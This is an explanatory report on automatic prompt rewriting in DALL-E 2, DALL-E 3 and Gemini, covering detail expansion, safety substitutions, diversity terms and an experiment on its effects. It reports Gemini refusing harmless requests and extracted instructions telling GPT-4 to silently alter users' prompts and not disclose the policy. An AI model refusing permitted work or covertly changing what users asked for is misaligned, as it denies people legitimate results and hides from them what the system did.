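The test was also lenient towards additions, because the judge had instructions to ignore objects that the prompt didn't mention. If GPT-4 added a dog to a request for a cat, the picture could still count as correct. When people rather than GPT-4 compared how well models followed prompts, they saw the expanded caption instead of the original, so they were rating how well the images matched GPT-4's wording. Neither test measured whether anyone wanted the new details. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) reports that when people tried to copy a target image, GPT-4's rewriting cut the benefit of using DALL-E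 3 by 58%.

### One request through ChatGPT

Betker and colleagues published the instructions they gave GPT-4 for expanding prompts in their research. GPT-4 had to turn short prompts into "extremely detailed and descriptive" ones of 15 to 80 words. In one of the three sample exchanges, a request for a frog playing dominoes became a frog in a jacket and jeans playing against an elderly raccoon, on a green tablecloth in a forest. The instructions did not forbid adding characters or mention asking the user first.

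ChatGPT itself used a longer set of instructions, which OpenAI has not confirmed. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* printed a text that users could get by asking the chatbot. Although a language model can invent such a text, ChatGPT probably did not, because it gave the same one to different accounts and much of the content agrees with what OpenAI published about the system. The text is probably a good guide to how ChatGPT worked in late 2023, but its exact wording is less certain, and OpenAI could change the instructions at any time.

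An example from Lin and colleagues shows the steps. The user's request was "Two baseballs to the left of three tennis balls."

1. ChatGPT passed the request to GPT-4 together with OpenAI's instructions, which the user didn't see.
2. Under the extracted instructions, GPT-4 would translate the request if it wasn't in English, then write up to four captions, as different from each other as possible. Each had to open with a type of image, such as a photo, a cartoon or an oil painting. GPT-4 also chose between a square, wide and tall picture.
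3. One of the resulting prompts began "Oil painting of a vintage setting". It kept the five balls and their positions, but the baseballs were now old, with faded markings, the tennis balls were white, and the brush strokes were visible.
4. DALL-E 3 received this text and drew the picture from it.

Lin and colleagues include the picture among their examples of DALL-E 3 following difficult prompts, and the balls make the request difficult. But the picture is an oil painting, which the user never asked for. This may be because GPT-4's instructions required it to name an image type and make the four captions differ. Someone who wanted a plain illustration for a counting worksheet would have had to notice the painting and ask for a change, or pick another of the four pictures.

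The prompt in this example is a single sentence, although the extracted instructions call for more than three. Either GPT-4 didn't always follow its instructions or Lin and colleagues were using a different version of them.

If the user then asked for a change, GPT-4 rewrote the whole caption instead of adding the request at the end. In one of Betker and colleagues' samples, the user asked for a man with a sword, and GPT-4 described a pale figure whose blade glowed blue. When the user wrote "make the light red", GPT-4 changed the colour of the glow and kept the rest of the caption nearly the same. ChatGPT could also reuse the seed, the number that determines the starting noise, which helps keep the second picture close to the first. The longer caption may make such corrections easier, because it specifies details that a short prompt would leave to chance again.

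### Three words about ducks

GPT-4 also rewrote prompts from developers who used DALL-E 3 through OpenAI's API rather than through ChatGPT. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *For Dalle-3 API users. Automatic prompt modification is a deep rabbit hole!*, one developer described sending the prompt "images of ducks" and noticing an unfamiliar field, `revised_prompt`, in the data returned with the picture.

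The revised prompt was 93 words long. It described a serene scene with ducks of many colours, some preening and others playing, on a body of water, "possibly a lake or pond". It also described reeds, water plants and sunlight on the water, all part of the habitat of "these charming waterfowls".

The original prompt didn't specify whether the ducks were on water, on a farm or on a plate, whether the picture was a photograph or a drawing, or how many ducks there were. GPT-4 put the ducks on water, without choosing between a lake and a pond, and left the medium and the number of ducks to the image model. A prompt can therefore become 30 times longer and still be underspecified, and some of the added words, such as "charming", give an image model very little to draw. The plural "images" may have been a request for several pictures, but the API returned only one DALL-E 3 image per request, so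 GPT-4 would have had to put several ducks into one scene either way.

The developer then sent "images of toys" three times and got three different scenes. The first two were children's playrooms with a toy train, and the third was a collection of toys on a pale surface. An image model would probably produce less variety from the original prompt alone, but all three scenes include wooden toys, building blocks and soft animals, and none has a games console or a plastic doll. GPT-4's own defaults for "toys" partly replaced those of DALL-E 3.

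### Rewriting instead of refusing

OpenAI rewrote prompts for safety as well as for better pictures. Its safety report on the model, the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), describes "prompt transformations" as one of several layers of protection. GPT-4 removed the names of public figures, described branded objects in generic terms and gave people specific attributes. Other protections included refusing requests, blocking certain words and checking the finished picture.

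In the report's examples, Kim Jong-un playing the ukulele on a beach in Hawaii became "a political leader", and LeBron James as a jockey became "a professional basketball player". Nelson Mandela in a Black Panther suit became a "well-respected elderly black politician", which still reveals a lot about who was meant. Removing a name didn't always keep the person out of the image, because an early version of the model sometimes drew public figures whom the prompt hadn't named. OpenAI responded with more refusals, a longer list of blocked names and a program that checks finished images for public figures.

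OpenAI tested the result on 500 machine-written prompts that asked for public figures. Public figures appeared in 2.5% of the images from the early version and in none from the launch version. The company also tried 500 prompts from early users that it considered likely to produce images of public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of these, the image component refused another 29.0%, 0.7% produced an image of a public figure, and the remaining 36.5% produced an image of something else. OpenAI doesn't report how many of those other images came from a rewritten prompt, so the test shows the combined effect of the layers but not how much the rewriting contributed.

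The extracted instructions go into more detail about names. GPT-4 had to "silently modify" any description that named or hinted at a specific person, even if the user had misspelled the name or asked for the prompt to stay unchanged. It had to avoid titles that could identify the person, so "president" became "politician" and "king" became "public figure". A name could stay if it would appear only as text in the image. The word "silently" occurs only in this rule, and OpenAI's publications support it less than any other part of the text. The system card describes the removal of names, but not an instruction to do so silently.

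ChatGPT could be a little more open with users about the rule for artists. When a user asked for the style of an artist who had worked within the last 100 years, GPT-4 replaced the name with three adjectives, a movement or period, and the artist's main medium. If the user asked about it, ChatGPT could say that it couldn't reference the artist, but it was not supposed to mention the policy.

The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* calls the practice "a stealth moderation system". The description fits individual conversations, since a user who asked for LeBron James and got an unknown player couldn't tell whether DALL-E 3 was bad at likenesses or had never received the name. It fits the policy less well, because OpenAI explained the practice publicly in the system card when the product launched.

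Rewriting a prompt can be better than refusing it. Someone who wants a joke about a basketball player on a racehorse may be happy with any tall player, and a refusal would deny them a harmless picture. But if the picture is pointless without the named person, a refusal is more useful, because the user learns at once that rewording the request won't help. The system could also have drawn the generic player and added a sentence saying it had left out the name.

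Replacing a brand name could remove what the user had asked for. In *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported asking for the OpenAI logo on a green background. The revised prompt described an emblem for "the concept of openness and artificial intelligence", and the picture showed a green coin with a dollar sign. GPT-4 had apparently treated the company's name as two ordinary ideas, perhaps to avoid the trademark.

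### Describing people

OpenAI calls the addition of specific attributes "grounding". A prompt is well grounded if it gives enough detail that the model doesn't have to rely on its defaults, so "an orange cat dancing to calypso music" is better grounded than "a cat dancing to music". GPT-4 was supposed to add attributes only if a prompt was too vague.

OpenAI used grounding mainly for people. In an early trial, the people in DALL-E 3's images were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI changed GPT-4's instructions to make it describe a wider variety of people. Given a prompt such as "A portrait of a veterinarian", GPT-4 would then write several scenes with different kinds of veterinarian. According to the extracted instructions, GPT-4 had to state the descent and gender of every person.

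An example in the system card suggests why it might matter to describe every person rather than only some. The prompt described a woman playing the violin beside a man playing the guitar, and gave only the man's ethnicity. DALL-E 3 tended to draw the woman as Asian too when the man was Asian, but not when he was African. This single prompt shows that an attribute can spread from one person to another, but not how often that happens.

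OpenAI compared six set-ups for grounding prompts. Some used GPT-4's original instructions and others used the tuned ones. In four of the six, a second language model also revised the prompt before DALL-E 3 received it.

| Second rewriting step | Score with original instructions | Score with tuned instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 64.0 (first deployed version) |
| GPT-4 | 71.6 | 75.3 |
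| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 71.1 | 77.1 |

The best set-up raised the score from 60.8 to 77.1, a gain of 16.3 points, but the one that OpenAI first deployed in ChatGPT raised it by only 3.2. OpenAI left out the second step, which accounted for most of the possible gain, because of trade-offs between speed, performance and user experience.

The scores combine accuracy on several tasks, and OpenAI warns that they are only meaningful relative to each other. A score of 64.0 therefore doesn't mean 64% of prompts came out well. The scores also reflect what OpenAI considered ideal behaviour, which included changing the prompts that needed it and varying the people described. A user who disagreed with some of those changes might have preferred results that scored lower.

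### When grounding went too far

OpenAI acknowledges that automatic rewriting can change a prompt's meaning, introduce biases and go against a user's preferences. Early versions especially had a problem OpenAI calls over-grounding, in which the rewriting changed details the user had given or added unnecessary ones.

In its clearest example, one version of a prompt about a kingdom of potatoes had only tiny potato kings with crowns, thrones and potato farms. In another version, the crowd of potato citizens included a middle-aged Filipino man with curly dark hair and a young white woman with freckles. GPT-4 had applied a rule about people to a scene without people, and DALL-E 3 drew a noticeably different picture. The extracted instructions tell GPT-4 to adjust "only human descriptions", which may have been meant to prevent this.

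In a second, subtler example, two prompts described an elderly man with a newspaper in a park and differed only in that one called him Japanese. The word changed his appearance, as intended, but it also changed the blurred park behind him. Someone who had imagined a park in Chicago would have got a different park because of a word about the man. If GPT-4 adds an attribute to fix one default, DALL-E 3 may apply other defaults that go with that attribute, and these can be just as stereotyped.

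These examples come from OpenAI, which had little reason to exaggerate them. But the report gives no rate, so it is unclear how common over-grounding was by the time the public could use the system.

### What people could see

In ChatGPT, users saw the picture and a short reply. In the sample conversation in OpenAI's launch announcement, *DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT*, a pupil asks for photorealistic cirrus clouds for a school report, and ChatGPT presents the images without showing the prompts it wrote. The announcement links to the system card but doesn't mention rewriting. OpenAI's product page, *About DALL·E 3*, says that ChatGPT "will automatically generate tailored, detailed prompts". OpenAI therefore presented rewriting as a selling point on that page, but users could start making pictures without learning about it.

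Users could click on an image to see and copy the prompt ChatGPT had written, according to *ChatGPT + DALL-E, finally*, a post on a personal blog, but not everyone found this feature. In January 2024, a forum user discovered the rewriting by accident while saving a picture, because the file name contained the start of an unfamiliar description. *Question regarding prompt-text used in Dall-e through ChatGPT* reproduces the user's own text, a short story about Axe, a character from the video game Dota 2. The file name described "a large, muscular, red-skinned warrior" and broke off partway through. The user eventually got the prompts by asking ChatGPT which ones it had used.

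That user wanted the full text so they could put the name of the game back and make a similar picture. A revised prompt can show a user why a picture went wrong, but only if the user suspects there is one to look for. The extracted instructions are contradictory about whether GPT-4 should tell users about the prompts. It was supposed to summarise them for the user after making the images, but another rule forbade it to list or refer to them before or afterwards.

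Developers had a more dependable source, because the API returned the exact revised prompt with every image. Their customers, such as someone making a card in a greeting-card app built on DALL-E 3, saw that prompt only if the developer chose to display it.

### Asking for less

No version of DALL-E 3 had a setting that turned the rewriting off, but ChatGPT users could ask in ordinary language for fewer changes. Lin and colleagues got ChatGPT to leave a prompt alone by asking it to "exactly repeat the same prompt", which they found useful when they wanted to change only a few words between pictures. They also asked for more detail when they needed a complicated poster or a book cover. According to the extracted instructions, though, asking ChatGPT to repeat a prompt exactly would not have kept a public figure's name in it.

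In the API, such requests were less reliable. The developer who started the thread about unwanted changes had asked for "acrylic painting of a sunflower with bees" and received a painting of a towering flower under a blue sky with wisps of cloud. Adding "Do not revise my prompt" made no difference. Someone who worked on DALL-E 3 at OpenAI then suggested a formula that began "I NEED to test how the tool works with extremely simple prompts" and forbade any extra detail, which worked for the sunflower. A second formula described the prompt to GPT-4 as already fully detailed, but it failed because the prompt was obviously short. Other users reported mixed results with similar wording.

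OpenAI's documentation also recommended the formula about testing, according to a passage that a developer quoted in *Dalle-3 is unusable via API*. The passage said that prompts were rewritten for safety and to add detail, and that developers couldn't disable the rewriting. OpenAI described rewriting more favorably in a guide for developers, which said that GPT-4 "conveniently" expanded a prompt about a grid of cubes with light, perspective and a digital finish.

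| Service | Where the revised prompt appeared | What the user could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | behind the image, or on request | ask for the prompt to stay as it was |
| OpenAI's API | in `revised_prompt` | add an instruction to the prompt |
| Microsoft's Azure | in `revised_prompt` | no setting to disable or customise it |

Microsoft described the rewriting as a way to get better and safer images "while maintaining intent". In its example, the rewrite of "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline" added a sunset, the Space Needle, Puget Sound and a snow-covered Mount Rainier. These additions would please many people who like Seattle, but not someone who wanted the skyline on a grey morning.

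The sunflower developer objected to this kind of addition as a photographer. The developer wrote that photography is "a subtractive art form", in which removing things makes a picture stronger, and that DALL-E 3 worked on the opposite assumption. Another developer in the thread asked for a parameter to turn the automatic revision off, and the OpenAI employee promised to pass the feedback on. A single switch would have been hard for OpenAI to offer, because the same step added the clouds and removed the names of public figures. But a system could do these tasks separately, leaving a short prompt about a sunflower as it is while still checking it for names.

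## What happened when image systems added race and gender to prompts?

A request for "a firefighter" names no race or gender, but a picture of a firefighter's face has to show a particular person. Unless the developer intervenes, the model tends to repeat the skew of its training pictures and often exaggerates it. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) tested several generations of the open model Stable Diffusion, and 94% to 100% of the firefighters they generated were men. Women make up 48% of scientists in US labour statistics but made up only 1% to 18% of those in the images.

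Developers of image systems have to choose what mix of people to show when a prompt doesn't specify race or gender. They could aim for the mix of people who do a job, the mix of people in the world, or equal shares of every group, and for firefighters these aims lead to different pictures. Leaving the default alone is also a choice, because it means accepting whatever mix the training pictures produced. OpenAI tried to correct the default in DALL-E 2 in 2022, and Google tried to do so in its chatbot Gemini in 2024.

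### DALL-E 2 and the unfinished signs

On 18 July 2022, OpenAI announced a technique to make DALL-E 2's images of people better reflect the diversity of the world's population. The company said the technique was "applied at the system level" when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, and gave "firefighter" as an example. It didn't explain what the technique did.

In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely after the change to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI gave no starting figure, but if the comparison is between shares of users, at most about 8% said so before the change, because the later share can't exceed 100%. The figure measures only how varied the images seemed to users, not whether they got the pictures they wanted.

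The first clue to the method came the same day, when a Twitter user, Andy Baio, gave DALL-E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells" (Offert and Phan, *A Sign That Spells*, 2022). Some of the resulting images showed people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". Richard Zhang of Adobe Research ran similar tests (New Scientist, *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image*, 2022). His prompt "a person holding a sign that says" produced an image of a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK". When he asked for pixel art of a stick figure in front of a text sign, he got a man with the caption "BLACK MALE".

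These prompts stop where the text of the sign should begin. If the system added "black" at the end, DALL-E 2 received "a person holding a sign that says black", which reads as a request to draw the word. Jamie Simon of the University of California, Berkeley, told New Scientist that generated images rarely contain coherent text unless it is in the prompt. Photographs of protest placards in the training data might explain one "BLACK" sign, but probably not the stick figure's caption too.

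The signs couldn't show how often OpenAI added words, because people shared their most striking results. They also didn't show which words were on the list or whether OpenAI had changed anything else. New Scientist couldn't run its own tests because OpenAI declined to give it access.

A spokesperson did confirm to the magazine that when a prompt described a generic person without giving race or gender, the system added them, "with weights based on the world's population". By that account, the weights didn't depend on the job, so about half of the firefighters in its images would be women, far more than in real fire brigades. Many audits use labour statistics as their standard instead of the world's population.

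Offert and Phan object that OpenAI's technique "did not fix the model but the user". In their view, the company treated the model as a finished account of visual culture and found it easier to correct what people asked for. They also call the fix self-serving, because it coincided with DALL-E 2's launch as a commercial product. The timing is weak evidence of motive, but they are right that the technique did not fix the model. Its defaults would return whenever a prompt reached it without the added race and gender terms.

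Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* gives an example in which a system rewrote the prompt but the image still showed little variety among the people in it. The system turned a request about rich people into a long description of elegant men and women in a ballroom, with champagne and crystal chandeliers. The new text didn't specify any variety among the guests.

### Gemini's historical pictures

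Google added image generation to Gemini in early February 2024, using its Imagen 2 model. Within three weeks, users were sharing pictures that put people of colour in historical settings where they wouldn't normally be found, as AP's *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity* put it. Critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke". Google paused the feature on 22 February, as Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*. The pause covered only images of people.

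Google's explanation came the next day from Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president. In Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, he admitted that some images were "inaccurate or even offensive" and named two causes:

- Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range".
- Over time, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended, and refused harmless prompts because it wrongly treated them as sensitive.

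An exchange in Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures* fits the second cause. Gemini refused to draw a white family, on the grounds that it couldn't generate images that specified ethnicity or race, but then drew a Black family. Raghavan wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to depict any group.

Raghavan defended the aim of showing a range of people. He argued that Gemini has users all over the world, and that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. But he said a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical context, should get what they asked for.

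His post mentions "tuning" but not rewritten prompts. Outsiders inferred the rewriting. According to a press report archived in the AI Incident Database, Gemini seemed to insert terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" into requests before passing them to the image model. The report relies partly on an X user's claim to have got Gemini to describe its own workings, which is weak evidence because a chatbot can invent such a description.

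ImageFX, another Google tool built on Imagen 2, provides a better clue. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* reports that ImageFX drew the historical scene correctly. This suggests that the error came from how Gemini handled the request, although the two tools may have differed in other ways. Rewriting is a likely explanation for the historical pictures, but Google's account doesn't confirm it. Rewriting would not explain the refusals, where the user got no picture.

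If Gemini did work like DALL-E 2, a check for missing race words would have treated "the Founding Fathers" like "a firefighter", because neither phrase names a race. But the Founding Fathers were particular men whose race is known, so the prompt was not ambiguous about race. Other titles are less clear. The Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI* reports that when a user asked for the "King of England", Gemini drew a middle-aged white man, Charles III, a young Black woman and a young Asian man. That set is wrong for someone who meant the reigning king, but someone illustrating a fairy tale might have liked the choice.

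### Measuring the historical errors

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, tested how diversity wording in prompts affects historical pictures. They used DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2, but couldn't include Gemini because Google had switched off its images of people. Their benchmark has 756 pairs, each matching a historical event with a group that took part in it. They used GPT-4o to identify from Wikipedia who had been there, and two volunteers who checked a sample found about 93% of its answers correct.

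The researchers asked for the faces of each group, with and without an added phrase such as "from diverse racial groups". Software then sorted the faces into seven racial categories. One of the scores counts a category as correct if it appears in the picture and was present at the event, or is missing from both.

| DALL-E 3 prompt | Racial categories correct |
|---|---|
| No added phrase | 64.9% |
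| Diversity phrase (two versions) | 56.6% and 56.4% |
| Diversity phrase plus retrieved historical facts | 68.6% and 69.5% |

Adding the phrase lowered accuracy by about eight points. When the prompt also included facts about who had taken part, the pictures were more accurate than with no intervention. A system could therefore look up the history before deciding whether variety makes sense.

Even without the phrase, DALL-E 3 showed more racial groups than had been present, possibly because GPT-4 was already adding descriptions of people to prompts. The gender results are harder to trust because, for one of the two phrases, DALL-E 3's four scores match Stable Diffusion's to the last decimal, which looks like a copying error.

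### How current models draw people

Gemini generates images of people again, and it still has demographic defaults. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) gave four nearly synonymous prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, and generated 400 images per prompt from each model. The table shows the share of people that face-analysis software classed as men.

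| Prompt, followed by "photorealistic" | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

A user would hardly expect "someone" and "an individual" to produce different genders. The software also classed about 96% of the people as white, and none of those in Gemini's 1,600 images as Black. The label "white" misses some variation, since Gemini's images had a wider range of skin tones than GPT's, though make-up and lighting affect such measurements. Balestri used the models through programming interfaces, and the companies' own apps may treat the same words differently.

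Image models show much more variety in gender and skin tone when they draw groups than when they draw one person. In *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026) ran 25 prompts based on university course topics on GPT Image 2 and Imagen 4. GPT Image 2 drew a man in 125 of its 134 pictures of one person, and all nine women appeared in images about user interfaces. In its group pictures, 52% of the people were men. Most people pictured alone also had light skin, while most groups included several skin tones.

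A group picture can show variety in one frame, but single portraits show it only across many requests, so a lecturer who needs one picture of a programmer won't see it. The study doesn't establish whether the mixed groups come from training or from a hidden instruction. Imagen 4 drew a woman in all ten of its single-person images about using AI, while GPT Image 2 drew a man in all ten.

For DALL-E 3, the audits contradict one another:

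- *BAFIS* (2026) found an equal split between men and women.
- Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, found too many women, and suggested that OpenAI's changes to their prompts might be the reason.
- In *The Digital Mirror* (2025), only 3.2% of the images for gender-balanced occupations showed women.

The studies used different occupations, which may explain some of the disagreement. GPT-4 also rewrote every prompt sent to DALL-E 3, so each audit tested the rewriting and the image model together, and its result is hard to attribute to either one. OpenAI could change the rewriting without notice, which makes an audit hard to repeat.

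Naming a race or gender in the prompt gets that group into the picture, but it leaves other defaults in place, such as how attractive the people look. Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, audited 27 image generators with prompts that mostly stated a person's ethnicity or nationality, sex and job but never mentioned looks. People rated the attractiveness of a sample of the faces from 1 to 7. For all 23 generators with enough rated images, the faces scored higher than photographs of real people. The photographs averaged 3.10, and GPT Image 2's faces scored 1.81 points higher. Automated measures also scored faces from prompts for white people above those for Black people in nearly every comparison.

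Defaults like these may affect people who never use an image generator. In a hiring experiment by the same researchers, 570 participants judged job applicants with photographs. Participants who saw AI-generated faces among the applicants advanced 72.5% of the real candidates to an interview, while those who saw only real faces advanced 77.4%. The researchers picked especially attractive generated faces, so ordinary ones might have a smaller effect or none.

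### Added words and other remedies

Adding words to a prompt can considerably change who appears in the images. In *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025), language models rewrote prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5, and the share of people of colour rose from 25.4% to around 55% with most of the rewriters. The better rewriters described visible features instead of just adding "diverse". But they had no information about which default needed correcting. None of them predicted that "an emotional person" would produce mostly women, so they varied the emotion, age and ethnicity and did little about gender.

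Dai and colleagues tested two instructions for reducing stereotypes in images from Qwen-Image. They scored the images out of 100, with higher scores for matching the prompt and for showing a weaker stereotype. Images from the original prompts scored 27.4. Adding a general instruction to make the image less stereotypical brought the score to 26.6, while naming the particular stereotype raised it to 36.0. When a different model judged a sample of the images, even naming the stereotype produced no significant gain.

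Rewriting can also overcorrect. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) found that with diversity wording in the prompt, DALL-E 3 showed all chief executives and software engineers as women, and Grok-2 showed few or no white people in several occupations. The language model can introduce its own skew. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) found that the built-in instructions of some image systems added demographic terms to neutral requests, and that removing the instructions reduced these additions.

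Retraining would answer Offert and Phan's objection because it changes the model itself, including how it handles prompts that a rewriter would miss. But new training alone doesn't guarantee improvement. *Newer Is Not Fairer* found that women's share of the images fell short of their share of the workforce by 27 percentage points in Stable Diffusion 1.5, 31 in the later SDXL and 20 in Stable Diffusion 3. Retraining aimed at balance might still work, but someone would have to choose a target mix. Users would also find retraining harder to inspect than a few words added to a prompt, which a system can show them.

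Asking the user, as Mehrabi and colleagues did with their identity prompts, leaves the choice to them. This suits someone illustrating a story about a particular doctor, but a question about skin colour before every picture of a person would soon become tiresome. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) proposes letting the user set a target once, such as equal shares of light, medium and dark skin. A language model then writes a separate prompt for each group. The image model still has to follow the prompt, and Qwen-Image kept drawing a man when Dai and colleagues asked for a woman mover.

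A set of varied images may be enough for users with no preference, who can pick one without answering questions. A set helps less when the user wants a single picture and takes the first. According to Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images*, Adobe's system instead favoured ethnicities common in the region given in the user's profile, unless the prompt named one. That rule is easy to explain, but it would work badly for a user in Oslo illustrating a story set in Lagos.

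### The argument over unseen corrections

The main argument for correcting defaults is about what people see. In The Daily Beast's *Image Generators Like DALL-E Are Mimicking Our Worst Biases*, Casey Fiesler, an AI ethics researcher at the University of Colorado Boulder, called OpenAI's method of adding words to prompts "a band-aid" but "better than nothing". She preferred it to pictures of only white men, and compared the issue to representation in films and other media, where people care about seeing themselves.

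Fiesler often hears the objection that AI should show the world as it is, and she responds by asking what is wrong with showing a better one. But many models don't show the world as it is. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found that image generators drew men in stereotypically male jobs about 12 percentage points more often than US labour figures would suggest. Someone who wants pictures to match reality therefore also has a reason to correct the default, though not to the point of making half of all firefighters women.

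Image systems can correct for bias without hiding the changes from users. A user in *DALLE*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, objected that people choose their words carefully to get accurate results, and that changing those words without consent spoils this work. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute told New Scientist that the secrecy makes it hard for the public to judge how much bias a model has inherited, and leaves people to speculate about the method.

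Both episodes support her last point, since outsiders had to infer the method from words on signs and from a chatbot's description of itself. If Gemini did add "South Asian" to a request for the Founding Fathers, a user who could see and edit the revised prompt would have spotted the mistake and deleted the words.

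## Does automatic rewriting bring people closer to the image they want?

A language model that rewrites a prompt may add details the user would have liked but didn't think of, or details that take the picture away from what they had in mind. The result probably depends on how definite the user's idea is. If they want to reproduce a particular picture, most invented details will be wrong, but if they need a logo for a brewery, many different pictures could work.

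The best evidence comes from two preregistered experiments that cover both kinds of goal and together include 3,750 people and nearly 37,000 prompts. In the first, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned people to image models with or without rewriting and had them copy a picture. They reported it in *As Generative Models Improve, We Must Adapt Our Prompts*. The December 2025 version, retitled *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, adds the second experiment, in which people designed logos.

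### Copying a picture and designing a logo

Participants had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts, and the researchers analysed the first ten. Everyone earned $4, and those whose best image was in the top fifth earned another $8. Participants could see their past prompts and images next to the task, but the image model did not retain them, so each prompt had to be self-contained.

In the copying task, each person tried to match one of 15 target images, such as a woman with a basket of groceries or an abstract painting of red and blue lines. The researchers later generated ten images from each prompt and averaged their cosine similarity to the target.

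In the logo task, each person received one of 15 short briefs. One came from a family brewery in Vermont that wanted a pine tree, hops and barley in its logo and left the rest open. A small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, then compared nearly 21 million pairs of logos and picked the one in each pair that met the brief better. From these results the researchers calculated a strength β for every logo, using the Bradley–Terry model:

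P(logo i beats logo j) = exp(βᵢ) / (exp(βᵢ) + exp(βⱼ))

People also judged about 19,000 pairs, but for some briefs they agreed with each other no more than chance would predict. The logo scores therefore reflect one language model's judgments. Nobody asked the participants whether they got the logo they wanted.

Each participant used one of three set-ups without knowing which:

- DALL-E 2;
- DALL-E 3 with the GPT-4 rewriting that OpenAI's API applied by default;
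- DALL-E 3 with a hidden instruction asking GPT-4 to leave the prompt as it was.

Despite the hidden instruction, GPT-4 still changed 59% of the prompts in that group, though it changed them less. The experiments therefore compare heavy rewriting with light rewriting, and a comparison with no rewriting might have shown a larger difference.

The researchers used OpenAI's own rewriting step unchanged, and describe it as typically adding detail or restructuring the language. It's unclear exactly what instructions OpenAI gave GPT-4 in the API, but GPT-4 received only the participant's text, not the target image. Participants didn't know their prompts might be rewritten and never saw the revised text.

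### Separating the model from the prompt

People who used DALL-E 3 may have done better than people who used DALL-E 2 because the model was better or because they wrote better prompts. In the copying task, DALL-E 3 users wrote prompts that were 24% (about seven words) longer, and the gap grew with each attempt.

To separate the two causes, Jahani and colleagues gave DALL-E 3 the prompts that people had written for DALL-E 2, and vice versa. The table shows the average similarity to the target in the copying task, relative to DALL-E 2 with the prompts written for it.

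| Prompts written by | Drawn by DALL-E 2 | Drawn by DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| users of DALL-E 2 | 0 (baseline) | +0.0084 |
| users of DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

Changing only the model, as in the top row, gives an improvement of 0.0084. The right-hand column keeps the better model and changes only the prompts, which adds 0.0164 − 0.0084 = 0.0080. The paper reports 0.0079 because it estimated each effect separately. About half of the improvement therefore came from the model and half from the way people adapted their prompts to it.

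This split depends on the order of the steps. Changing the prompts first adds 0.0020, a difference that could be chance, and then changing the model adds the remaining 0.0144. The longer prompts helped only with a model that could follow them.

In the logo task, the better model accounted for 93% of the improvement. The prompts people wrote for DALL-E 3 added little, and that small gain could be due to chance. A brief that names a pine tree, hops and barley already contains most of what the judge was looking for, so the user's wording mattered less.

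### What the rewriting changed

| Average gain over DALL-E 2 | Copying (similarity) | Logos (β) |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3, rewriting mostly suppressed | 0.0164 | 0.8075 |
| DALL-E 3, default rewriting | 0.0069 | 0.8337 |

In the copying task, rewriting cut DALL-E 3's gain over DALL-E 2 by 58% (1 − 0.0069/0.0164). Without rewriting, the gain was 0.19 standard deviations, which Jahani and colleagues consider noticeable. Rewriting removed about 0.11 standard deviations of it. The 58% figure is the same in the 2024 and 2025 versions of their paper.

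The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 76% for the reduction, which looks too narrow. The gain in the rewriting group was barely statistically significant (p = 0.042), so it could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 0.014. A rough calculation from the reported margins puts the reduction between about 25% and 90%. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because the group with less rewriting did significantly better on first attempts, best attempts and average, and a second measure of similarity gave the same result.

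For logos, rewriting raised the gain by 3.2%, but the confidence interval runs from −5.6% to 12.1%, so the effect may be zero or slightly negative. The estimated effect is small. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an average logo made with full rewriting would beat one made with little rewriting about 51% of the time, whereas an average DALL-E 3 logo would beat an average DALL-E 2 logo about 69% of the time. The experiment is good evidence that rewriting didn't do logos much harm, but only weak evidence that it helped.

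Both experiments used DALL-E 3, which OpenAI has since retired, and participants couldn't ask for changes such as "make it darker" as they could in ChatGPT. The exact figures may therefore not apply to current products. The difference between the two tasks is more likely to hold, because it doesn't depend on anything specific to DALL-E 3. Without information about the target image, a rewriter may add wrong details, and these do more harm when only one picture is right.

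### Why the copies got worse

GPT-4 may have dropped details that participants had written, but the reported similarity scores can't confirm this. The researchers compared each prompt with its revised version using a score that ignores word order and equals 100 for an exact match. The average was 44 with full rewriting and 77 with the hidden instruction, which shows that GPT-4 changed a lot. But additions lower the score as well as deletions, so a rewriter that kept every word and made the prompt about three and a half times as long would also score around 44.

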